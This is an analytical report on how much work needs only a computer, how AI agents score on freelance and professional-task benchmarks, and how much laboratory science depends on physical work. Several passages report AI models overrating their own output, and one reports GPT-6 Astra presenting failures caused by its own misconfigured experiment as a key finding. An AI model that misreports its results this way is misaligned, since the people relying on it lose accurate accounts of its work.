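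Exposure scores can't replace physical labels either. In the 2023 ratings, about a fifth of the tasks GPT-5 later labeled as physical had an exposure score above 0.1, according to Mouchel and colleagues. Some may be labeling errors, and others may be physical tasks that a chatbot can help with, like the mechanic's repair.

People disagree just as much on subtle questions. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) had four people score 200 task statements from 0 to 100, with high scores for tasks where the worker produces something, such as a report, and low scores for tasks where the worker judges whether something is right. Two scorers differed by 24 points on average, and when Gan sorted the scores into three groups, two scorers' ratings fell in the same group for only 58 percent of statements. One person's average score was 55.5 and another's was 74.3.

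A language model did better than each individual scorer in the same test. Gan left out each person in turn and correlated that person's scores, and the model's, with the average of the other three. The model's correlation was higher every time. A good model may therefore label better than a single reader, at least where readers disagree a lot.

The check on the 34 percent figure in the Epoch AI article was limited, because the article's author was the only reader. He read a small random sample of the labels and thought they seemed accurate, but seeing a label before judging it makes it easier to agree with. Whether a task can be done remotely is also probably harder to judge consistently than whether it involves touching something, so the 34 percent figure may have needed more checking than the others, and it received the least.

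### From tasks to occupations

Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. The Epoch AI method labeled all five of the most important tasks as remote in about 13 percent of occupations, and all of the top three in 18 percent. If the 34 percent of tasks labeled remote were scattered at random, those shares would be less than half a percent (0.34⁵) and about 4 percent (0.34³). Still, more than four-fifths of occupations have at least one task among their top three that the method labeled as having to be done in person.

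The 13 percent isn't directly comparable with Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent, for two reasons besides the change in standards since the pandemic. Epoch counted occupations, so a tiny one counts as much as one with millions of workers, while Dingel and Neiman counted jobs. Epoch's rule is also very strict, because one in-person task among the top five disqualifies an occupation, even if that task takes an hour a month.

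Patwardhan and colleagues used a looser rule, counting an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of its weighted total. For their test, they chose the digital occupations with the highest total pay, up to five per sector, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

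The list includes software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also registered nurses, pharmacists, shipping clerks, recreation workers and the supervisors of police officers. Nurses alone earn $323 billion, more than a tenth of the total. By Dingel and Neiman's method, however, only 5 percent of healthcare practitioners' jobs could be done at home. Presumably GPT-4o classifies monitoring a patient or coordinating care as information work when a one-line task statement doesn't mention the bedside.

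This does little harm to a test of AI, because Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical tasks from the test. A nursing task in the test is something like a report, so it doesn't matter that the same nurse also gives injections. But the $3 trillion is the full pay of people in those occupations, including the pay for the injections, so it doesn't measure the value of work that needs only a computer.

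Patwardhan and colleagues checked their digital shares against measures of job content that the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor developed in 2011. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on analytical and interpersonal work and lower on manual work, which supports the general ranking. But the older measures also come from O\*NET, and interpersonal work includes plenty of work that people do face to face, so the comparison can't show whether somebody could do a digital task remotely.

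Histology technicians prepare thin slices of tissue for examination under a microscope. Every one of their tasks failed the physical test that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used, so they scored zero, as did dishwashers and stonemasons. Only 47 of the 894 occupations had that score. Technicians presumably spend some time on records and email too, but no method of labeling tasks can count that time if no task statement covers it.

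Patwardhan and colleagues pooled histology technicians with five other clinical laboratory occupations because the pay data they used listed all six under one code. A combined digital share for that group could hide the histology technicians' share of zero.

Microbiologists' bench work fails the physical test, but they also write reports and analyse data, which language models can speed up. They score above the median on the 2023 exposure measure and below it on the index from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink. The same is true of biochemists, medical scientists, chemical technicians and hospitalists (doctors who look after patients in hospital). Only 48 occupations fit this pattern, and half of them are in science or healthcare.

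A much smaller figure comes from WORKBank, a Stanford database about which tasks workers want AI agents to take over. Yijia Shao and colleagues filtered 18,796 O\*NET tasks and kept 2,131, or 11 percent. They were selecting tasks for a survey, not estimating how much work needs only a computer.

### Counting tasks, workers and wages

The researchers' ways of weighting tasks can differ widely. Suppose everyone in an occupation does one task hourly and rates its importance 5 out of 5. Only 40 percent do another task, they do it once a year, and its importance is 2. The table shows how much more the hourly task counts under each method.

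| Method | How it weights a task | Hourly task's weight relative to the yearly one |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for its 34 percent | Every statement counts once | 1 |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Importance | 2.5 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Average of frequency, importance and relevance, each divided by its maximum | About 3 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | 2 to the power of importance, times relevance | 20 |

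The gap would probably be far larger if measured in hours. In a separate estimate of how often Americans do each activity, Tomlinson and colleagues count "hourly or more" as 2,080 times a year and "yearly or less" as once.

In practice, the choice among these weights seems to matter less than that extreme example suggests. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink calculated occupation scores with and without importance weights, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.9995. Gan also found that equal, importance and frequency weights gave essentially the same occupation scores for producing versus judging. Most tasks on an occupation's list are probably fairly important to it, so weighting them changes the scores little.

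Neither result tests weights based on how long tasks take. Mouchel and colleagues come closest, but they had to derive their time shares from O\*NET's answers about relevance and frequency, which don't record hours.

Occupations also differ in size. In the 2023 data that Tomlinson and colleagues used, the United States had about 2,200 mathematicians and 2.9 million customer service representatives, but a count of task statements gives the two similar influence. For exposure, at least, the overall distortion is small. The 2023 ratings average 0.345 if every occupation counts equally and 0.352 if every worker does, according to Mouchel and colleagues, who used official employment figures.

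Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found a bigger change with 94.5 million job records from online professional profiles. Their index averages 29 across occupations, but at least 34 in every tenth of the pay scale. That difference may come mostly from the data, because cleaners and farm workers are less likely than managers to have such profiles.

Pay affects the share more than the number of workers does, but none of these studies reports the share of wages paid for tasks that need only a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose occupations, not to value their tasks. Epoch AI's 34 percent is a share of task statements, but its model of economic output uses the figure as the initial share of work that people can do remotely. The closest figure that any of these studies cites is Dingel and Neiman's 46 percent of wages, which covers whole jobs.

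The missing figure can be roughly estimated from the results of Mouchel and colleagues, who divide workers into five equal groups by pay. On the 2023 ratings, average exposure rises from 0.18 in the lowest-paid group to 0.50 in the highest. Weighting the groups by the middle of their pay bands gives an average of about 0.4, roughly 15 percent higher than the 0.35 when every worker counts equally. Dingel and Neiman's estimate rose by about 24 percent when they counted wages instead of jobs.

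If the remote share of tasks rises with pay in a similar way, 34 percent of tasks would correspond to about 40 percent of wages. This is a guess, because exposure and remote work are different things and the calculation assumes that an hour of desk work is worth as much as any other hour in the same job. A proper estimate would not be hard to make, since the task labels, time shares and pay data already exist. The main work would be to produce better-checked labels for which tasks people can do remotely.

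Until someone makes one, the right figure depends on the question:

- **How much listed work could a person do with only a computer and a connection?** Epoch's 34 percent is the closest match, because it excludes work that people must do in person. It also has the thinnest checking.
- **How many tasks need no hands?** The answer is 56 to 58 percent. This is the more useful range for judging how much work would need robots, and it has the best evidence behind it.
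- **How many occupations are remote in all their main tasks?** Epoch's labels give 13 percent of occupations, which is not a share of workers.
- **Which occupations have enough desk work to test AI on?** The 60 percent rule answers this, and it admits nurses.

The national figures are not much help for a single profession. To learn about microbiologists, for example, it is better to read the labels on their own tasks. A typical occupation has only about 20 task statements, so checking them by hand takes a few minutes.

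## How much of the computer part can AI already do?

The labels in the previous section describe what a person could do with a computer and an internet connection, not whether an AI system can do the same work to a standard that a client would pay for. The best evidence on AI's ability comes from giving it real assignments and having people judge the results. On the broadest such test, the top score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026. Success rates on other tests range from zero to more than 80 percent, largely because researchers set different work and applied different standards.

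### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 freelance projects, most of which professionals had already been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, built it with the data company Scale AI. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects and kept 240 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025).

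Every project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. A tree-care company wanted a 60-second animated advertisement set to a voiceover. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some took more than 100 hours, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

An AI agent is a system that can use software to carry out a job by itself. For each project, three graders compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the work commissioned. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement over a checklist because some work, especially in design, could meet every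 item on a list and still look unprofessional. A second freelancer would surely fail some of these comparisons too, so human level on this scale is below 100 percent.

The graders agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time. Two people who each passed 3 percent of the work at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex, so this early figure is little help in judging recent scores.

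The projects are also unrepresentative of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, work that depends on dealing with clients or a team, such as tutoring and project management, and back-end programming, which graders could not easily inspect in a web browser. Leaving out tutoring probably overstates how much remote work AI can do, while leaving out programming probably understates it. The projects cost about $144,000 for more than 6,000 hours of work, or at most $24 an hour on average, so few of them can resemble the work of a senior lawyer or engineer.

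### From six projects to 99

At launch the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the whole set's value. Graders found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI agents' submissions, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent. Failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

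In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, completed 15.8 percent of freelance projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1 percent for the same round. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the higher figure covers only the 218 projects evaluators could score before the U.S. government restricted access to the model. That is about 35 completed projects, while 15.8 percent is about 38 of 240 and is probably the score after evaluators finished.

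Both figures are now out of date. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, later listed 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, for the model it released in November. That is more than double Fable 5.1's score.

Some of the rise between October and July came from better working conditions for the agents. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's output, because agents tended to overrate their own work. The model matters a great deal too, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored only 8.3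 and 6.3 percent under much the same conditions. A $150 limit is three-quarters of the median project's price, so using an agent that can do the job does not always save much money.

The Center for AI Safety also checked whether AI does worse on the freelance projects that took professionals longer, and found that the success rate was flat or rose slightly. In coding, by contrast, success tends to fall as tasks get longer, and researchers often summarise a model's ability as the length of task it can reliably finish. Current models finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. So the time an expert needs for a desk task is a poor guide to whether AI can take it over.

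People still have to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its pass mark until it matched human graders on four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human graders, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. Its pass rates were two to three times those of the human graders, although it ranked the models almost correctly.

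One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The brief called for a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a professional would produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the model to notice, and AI systems are still weak at using 3D software. Human graders could miss such flaws too. At launch they took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, although Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success. *Remote Labor Index*, one of Epoch AI's reviews of AI tests, labels the test "Not enough info" instead of giving a verdict.

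### Shorter tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval test gives AI shorter assignments with complete instructions. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took them about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's product with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good.

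In the 2025 results from Patwardhan and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI has since reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Because ties count as successes, two equally good professionals would each score somewhat above 50 percent, so the 2025 result was a little short of human level and the later ones are probably past it.

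GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 70 percent of comparisons on GDPval, but on only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects.

Besides physical tasks, GDPval leaves out work that depends on a lot of unwritten know-how, confidential personal data, specialised company software or talking to other people. The model also gets only one attempt, with no chance to ask what the client meant or revise a draft after comments, which is how professionals spend much of their time.

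Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that fields should not be chosen by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and trading, where they expect the best models to matter most. This is a sensible way to track the newest models, but it is less useful for estimating how much of the economy's desk work AI can do, because that requires testing ordinary fields as well.

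### What workers and colleagues accept

Researchers at MIT had workers rate AI's output on text-based tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits, and 9 meant superior. Fortune (2026) reported that in late 2025 models scored at least 7 on about 65 percent of tasks, while the chance of a 9 never went above 50 percent. These figures don't show that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job needs several steps, creativity or precision, as Fortune concluded. Work rated 7 or 8 has not failed, and plenty of human work would also fall short of a 9.

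Epoch AI used a stricter standard, the one it applies to its own staff. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks to AI, and the AI failed all of them. In a larger test, Epoch then gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a rubric listing the points on which Epoch would judge a human employee.

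Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the rubric points on average. The three would still have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work if a colleague had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement.

Some of the mistakes were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A careful researcher would have checked the setup for a fault first. The limit takes a minute to fix, but someone has to notice the problem.

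The newer models did not reach the standard either. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong also found that models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better work by people. This fits the overconfidence that led the Center for AI Safety to add a critic.

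This is a small test of one research organisation's work, and the staff who wrote the standard also applied it. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once AI can usually do them keeps the average down, so the results understate how much of Epoch's work AI already does.

### What people use AI for

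Actual use is lower than many of these results might suggest. In 2026 Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks people were using Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94 percent and the observed share was 33 percent.

Neither figure measures the automation rate. The 94 percent is based on exposure ratings. The 33 percent leaves out people who use other companies' AI, and it doesn't show whether the results were good. Part of the gap exists because employers need time to approve new tools and reorganise work around them. Observed use is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do.

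Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (August 2026) reported on a survey of 1,106 employed American adults. Twenty percent said AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. Among people who do a given task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for the task where AI use was most common. Respondents may check and correct everything AI produces, so these figures don't show that AI met a professional standard without help.

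### Why the results disagree

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects, many in design and media | A client would accept the work, and it is as good as the professional's | 41.3% of projects, November 2026 |
| GDPval | Tasks with full instructions, from 44 occupations | An expert prefers the AI's product or calls a tie | 83% of comparisons, March 2026 |
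| MIT worker ratings | Text-based tasks | At least 7 out of 9, usable without edits | About 65% of tasks, late 2025 |
| Epoch staff work | Tasks from one research organisation | Every point an employee would have to meet | No tasks; at best 82% of points, November 2026 |

Much of the difference between these results comes from the standard each study used. Epoch's October test and the MIT study both reported 65 percent, but in the MIT study that was the share of tasks done well enough to use, while in Epoch's test the average task was about 65 percent right and none was good enough. An adequate but unpolished report could pass with the MIT raters, lose to a professional's version on GDPval, and need revision by Epoch's standard.

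Software accounts for much of the difference between GDPval and the freelance projects. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GDPval is mostly writing, web research and administrative work, whereas many freelance projects need 3D, video or audio programs. Early agents were poor at using these programs through the screen. GPT-5 passed 0.8 percent of the projects when it could operate graphical programs and 1.7 percent when it worked through typed commands.

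Agents have become better at operating a computer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. But operating the programs is not enough. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 scored 87.2 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent on a newer version of the test, yet Fable 5.2 passed almost twice as many freelance projects. The rest of the difference probably comes from noticing and fixing problems before handing over the work, such as a drawing that looks amateurish or a floor plan that doesn't match the sketch.

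GDPval and the freelance projects both provide complete briefs, which makes them easier than ordinary employment. For the freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues got the brief and files from the freelancer who did each job, so that nothing necessary would be missing. Most employees don't get complete briefs. They rely on things colleagues have told them, such as which client hates long reports or that last year's figures contain an error. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval's instructions, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context themselves, and even good examples did not always help. Fable 5.1 had many samples of the house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

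These findings make it risky to turn any single score into a share of the economy's work. For example, multiplying Epoch's 34 percent of tasks by the 41 percent automation rate would imply that AI can now do about 14 percent of all tasks. But the 41 percent comes from cheap freelance projects with complete briefs, and the 34 percent comes from one-line task descriptions that cover surgeons' records as well as accountants' ledgers. Experts also spend part of their desk time deciding what to work on and whether to trust a result, and freelance briefs rarely include these decisions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest models are close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that their remaining gaps have become harder to describe.

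## How much laboratory and field science can be done at a desk?

Most stages of a research project need only a computer, and a professor who runs a laboratory may spend just a few hours a week collecting data. But in experimental fields somebody has to produce the measurements before anyone can analyse them. This is often the slow part, and a mistake at the bench can set a project back by months. The AI tests in the previous section mostly avoided this problem, because the files usually came with the assignment.

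### From a question to an accepted result

The table follows a typical experimental project. Real projects return to earlier stages, for example when a pilot run fails or a reviewer asks for another measurement.

| Stage | Is a computer enough? | What someone must do on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and choosing a question | Yes | Nothing |
| Designing the study | Mostly | Find out what the room, instrument or site allows |
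| Getting ready | Only for orders and permits | Build equipment, prepare samples, train animals |
| Collecting data | Only if the data already exist | Run and repair instruments, handle samples, visit sites |
| Noticing faults | Only if the fault shows in the data | See, hear or feel that something is wrong |
| Analysing data | Yes | Nothing |
| Writing and answering reviewers | Yes, unless they want more experiments | Go back to the bench |

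Preparing an experiment can take longer than the rest of the work. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuroscience student who records brain activity in rats. Acquiring and training the animals takes about six months, and building the tiny implants by hand takes about three. The surgery that follows usually lasts eight hours and once took a colleague closer to 16. If a rat dies in surgery, the student loses the months spent training it. Software that analysed his recordings instantly would not shorten any of these steps.

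Faults are easy to miss from a desk. In another laboratory, somebody left an incubator door open, which ended the experiment and delayed the work for weeks. A careful analyst might later see that the cells looked odd, but could not learn from the data file that the door had been open. By contrast, the fault that GPT-6 Astra missed in Epoch AI's test was visible in the data.

### How scientists spend their time

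American professors expect to work 48.6 hours a week over the next five years, according to *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025). They expect to spend 18.5 of those hours (38 percent) on research, 4.5 on raising money, 7.5 on administration, and 18.1 on teaching and other work. Chemistry World reports the same share for research from a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature*, in which researchers under 35 spent more than half their time on research.

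The only source here that even roughly divides research into bench work and desk work is Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* (2016), an informal one-question poll of about 95 neuroscientists. The median share of research time was 26 percent for data analysis and 24 percent for data collection. Answers varied more for these two activities than for any other. The data collection figure is only a loose guide to physical work, since running a brain scanner involves a lot of sitting at a screen.

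If professors split their research time as these neuroscientists did, they would collect data for about four and a half hours a week, or 9 percent of their working time. This very rough figure probably overstates professors' hands-on work because, as Hou and colleagues also point out, students and technicians do much of it. Weighting by salary would reduce the share of bench work further, as it did for the invented researcher and her technicians in the first section.

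Professors are also a minority of scientists. *The national survey of academic researchers* reports that in 2021, 42 percent of American scientists and engineers with doctorates worked at educational institutions and 37 percent at for-profit companies. A company chemist doesn't lecture and may spend far more of the week at the bench than a professor. A good estimate for science as a whole would need time diaries from everyone in the laboratory, including technicians.

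### When the laboratories closed

In spring 2020, governments and universities closed most laboratories almost at once, but scientists still had their computers. If most research needs only a computer, research time should not have fallen much.

On 13 April 2020, Myers, Tham and colleagues sent a survey to about 480,000 email addresses of published scientists in the United States and Europe (*Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, 2020). Within a week, 4,535 professors and other heads of research groups had completed it. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54, and their research time by 24 percent.

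Fields that depend on laboratories lost the most research time, with biochemistry, biology, chemistry and chemical engineering losing 30 to 40 percent. Mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics lost the least. Losses differed by as much as fourfold between fields, which implies a loss of about 10 percent in the least affected. Desk-based fields had no experiments to stop, so their loss presumably reflects childcare, illness, online teaching and worry. If we subtract that loss, scientists in bench fields lost perhaps 20 to 30 percent of their research time because they could not get into the laboratory.

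That estimate has two weaknesses. Only 1.6 percent of the scientists contacted responded, and people with a strong story to tell were probably more likely to do so. Myers and colleagues also found that, with other factors held constant, the closure of a scientist's own facility made almost no difference, while having a child of five or younger went with a 17 percent larger fall in research time. The closures may still have been the main problem, because working in a bench field also predicted a larger fall, and so few laboratories stayed open that there was little to compare the closed ones with.

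Korbel and Stegle (2020), in *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life scientists*, surveyed a more junior group in the same month. Of their 881 respondents, 72 percent were trainees and 17 percent were professors. Seventy-seven percent said their institute had closed to all but essential staff. Among researchers who work in "wet" laboratories, with samples and chemicals, 73 percent had lost some of their work, compared with 31 percent of computational, or "dry", researchers. Only 10 percent of the wet-laboratory researchers said they were still at least 80 percent as productive as before.

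The dry researchers did better, but only 29 percent of them reached that level. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on computational biology early career researchers* (2025) cites earlier surveys in which they were relatively unaffected. Most still had a bad spring, even with all the necessary files at home.

Many experimentalists turned to desk work. In Korbel and Stegle's whole sample, 43 percent spent more time on data analysis and 45 percent spent more time writing papers or theses. Submissions to the microbiology journal *mBio* rose sharply. Casadevall and Clark (2024) argue in *Estimating the productivity cost of administrative duties and work-related engagements* that closed laboratories could not have been producing more research, so scientists must have been writing up a backlog, with fewer distractions from travel and meetings.

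Scientists can write up data they have already collected from a desk, but that backlog runs out. In *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity*, Meirmans, Postma and colleagues (2025) used the submission records of 25 ecology and evolution journals, covering 233,289 manuscripts from 2012 to mid-2023. They chose these fields partly because they produced few papers about COVID-19, which had inflated the counts elsewhere. They projected the trend from before March 2020 forward and compared it with actual submissions. Submissions had been growing by about 2 percent a year. They jumped by 11 percent when the pandemic began, then fell by about 13 percent a year relative to the old trend.

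With those numbers, the extra papers would have lasted about ten months, and by mid-2023 submissions would have been roughly a quarter below the projection. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the straight-line projection ignores that growth was already slowing before the pandemic. Missing data can't explain all of the shortfall. Universities in several countries also lost money and staff, and the drop was steep in Brazil and the United States but mild in Switzerland and Austria. Meirmans and colleagues could not separate laboratory, field and theoretical papers, which would have been the best test. Still, ecologists depend heavily on fieldwork, and nearly 80 percent of those in an earlier American survey reported barriers to doing it.

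Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2020 survey in January 2021 with the same sampling method, and reported the results in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*. By then, scientists were working only 2.2 hours a week less than normal. But those who had not worked on COVID-19 reported starting 36 percent fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019, or about one fewer than the usual three.

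The decline was much the same across fields, which surprised the researchers. If closed laboratories had caused it, chemists should have cut back more than economists. The researchers suspect a cause that all scientists shared, such as the loss of face-to-face contact, which often leads to new ideas and collaborations. So the part of science that took longest to recover may have been work that a task list would class as desk work, though even scientists who work at desks seem to have needed more than a desk to do it.

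Experiments took time to restart after laboratories reopened. According to *Survey Says*, a report on a June 2020 survey, 65 percent of laboratories had mostly or completely shut. Researchers expected to need about six months to return to a reasonable level of work, and in some cases up to two years. They first had to revive frozen cells and breed new animals, and working harder does little to speed up breeding.

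### What laboratory accidents destroy

The 2020 closures also shut schools and offices, so it is hard to isolate the effect of losing a laboratory. Fires, floods and break-ins allow a cleaner comparison because they affect one research group but not similar groups elsewhere. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studies about 100 such events in Europe and North America, excluding any with human casualties. Baruffaldi and Gaessler matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads to a scientist elsewhere with a similar field, career stage and publication record.

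Scientists whose laboratories were damaged went on to publish 16 percent fewer papers than the scientists they were matched with, and the gap was still there 20 years later. The loss of papers in the top 5 percent by quality was about twice as large as in the bottom half. Colleagues in the same department whose laboratories escaped damage showed no real change, so gossip, grief or a poorer university can't easily explain the result.

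The scientists who lost only equipment and materials they could buy again recovered within about two years. The lasting damage came from losing things they had made themselves, such as instruments, animal strains and collections of specimens. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 cost an estimated $4 million, but one scientist thought the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

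Like the invented researcher's two hours a month at her instrument, an hour a week spent looking after a specimen collection can matter to every paper from the laboratory. But an average loss of 16 percent means that most of the work continued. Some scientists in older laboratories recovered by changing topic, which suggests that their old materials had kept them on a line of research with less left to find. The 16 percent figure also depends on how much each accident destroyed, so it is not the share of science that is physical.

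### Why AI use has stayed at the desk

For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou and colleagues interviewed 12 people who do laboratory work or fieldwork, in subjects including nuclear fusion, biochemistry, robotics and primate behaviour. Where they could, the researchers visited people's workplaces and asked them to explain their work beside their own equipment. Five of the 12 used AI every day. Eight used it for programming, and most of the others used it for planning, reading or writing. The interviewees rarely used it at the bench.

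The most common reason was the consequences of a mistake. The student with the rats asked how much time AI would save him and how much he would lose if it was wrong. Fusion researchers get few chances to use the large shared lasers their experiments need, so a bad measurement may be impossible to repeat. Mistakes in desk work are usually easier to fix because someone can run the analysis again.

AI is also hard to use in many laboratories. Some fusion researchers work in clean rooms where they can't bring phones, laptops or even paper notebooks because of contamination. The student who works with rats can't take a phone into his experiment room because its signals may interfere with the recordings. A primate researcher doesn't want a bright screen to distract the chimpanzees, and he prefers a clipboard when his gloves are dirty.

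The third obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words. A robotics student at a remote field site could not get useful help from ChatGPT because she couldn't describe how her robot was moving. A biochemist said AI could draft small pieces of a protocol but not plan a whole experiment, because it didn't know the layout of her laboratory or how long it took to get between rooms. One company considered automating the placing of delicate tissue samples under a microscope but decided that a person was more reliable.

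There were exceptions. The primate researcher, building equipment in the field from whatever he could find, asked ChatGPT which blade to use on acrylic. A psychology student nearly cancelled a day of experiments because of a faulty graphics card, then worked through ChatGPT's list of possible causes. As with the mechanic in the first section, a person did the work with advice from AI.

The interviews are good evidence of what these 12 people do and worry about, but they don't test what AI can do. Most participants were thinking of text chatbots, and the group leaned towards young researchers open to using AI. A screen fixed to the wall of a clean room would get around the ban on phones, and a camera could watch the incubator door. When asked for ideas, participants mostly wanted this kind of help: reminders, automatic notes and a warning before an expensive error. Teaching a machine to feel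 whether a fusion fuel capsule is sitting correctly looks much harder.

### How different fields check a result

Desk work can produce a finished result in mathematics but only a proposal in the empirical sciences, which need evidence from physical experiments. King (2026) draws this distinction in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Once a mathematician has a proof, it only needs checking, and a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step, can do that.

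| Field | What settles a claim | What it often waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof | Finding the proof |
| Much of computer science | A proof, or running the program | Computing time |
| Materials science | Making the material and measuring it | Synthesis, instruments, scarce ingredients |
| Cell biology and neuroscience | Repeated experiments | Growth, training, surgery |
| Ecology | Observations in the field | Seasons, travel, finding the animals |
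| Particle physics | Data from a large detector | Building the machine and getting time on it |
| Medicine | Trials in people | Patients, and time for the disease to respond |

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will speed up fields very unevenly for this reason, with those that can check results on a computer moving fastest. The team works at Google DeepMind and proposes markets for sharing scarce laboratory resources, so it has some interest in describing those resources as the limit, but its examples are sound. In materials science, AI can now propose millions of crystal structures, but chemists still have to make the promising ones to find out whether they exist as predicted and are useful.

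How much of the work can be done at a desk depends on the specialty as much as the field. A computer scientist who designs chips eventually needs a physical chip to test, and one who studies how people use software needs participants. Many astronomers and geneticists can work for years on data that others have collected. The share of desk work can also grow as physical steps get faster and cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, which moved much of genetics from the bench to the computer.

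### Clinical trials

Drug development is the clearest example of a gating step. A promising molecule goes through laboratory and animal tests, then several stages of trials in people, and each stage depends on the results of the one before. Tomašev and colleagues say this staged testing can take a decade. They also cite estimates that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, and that the cost after inflation has roughly doubled every nine years, even as computers improved and screening of molecules got faster.

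Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, and d is the difference the drug makes, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial of a drug with an effect size of d = 0.5 needs 64 patients per group. Halving the effect size to 0.25 quadruples that number to 256. New drugs often have to compete with treatments that already work fairly well, so the remaining improvement tends to be small.

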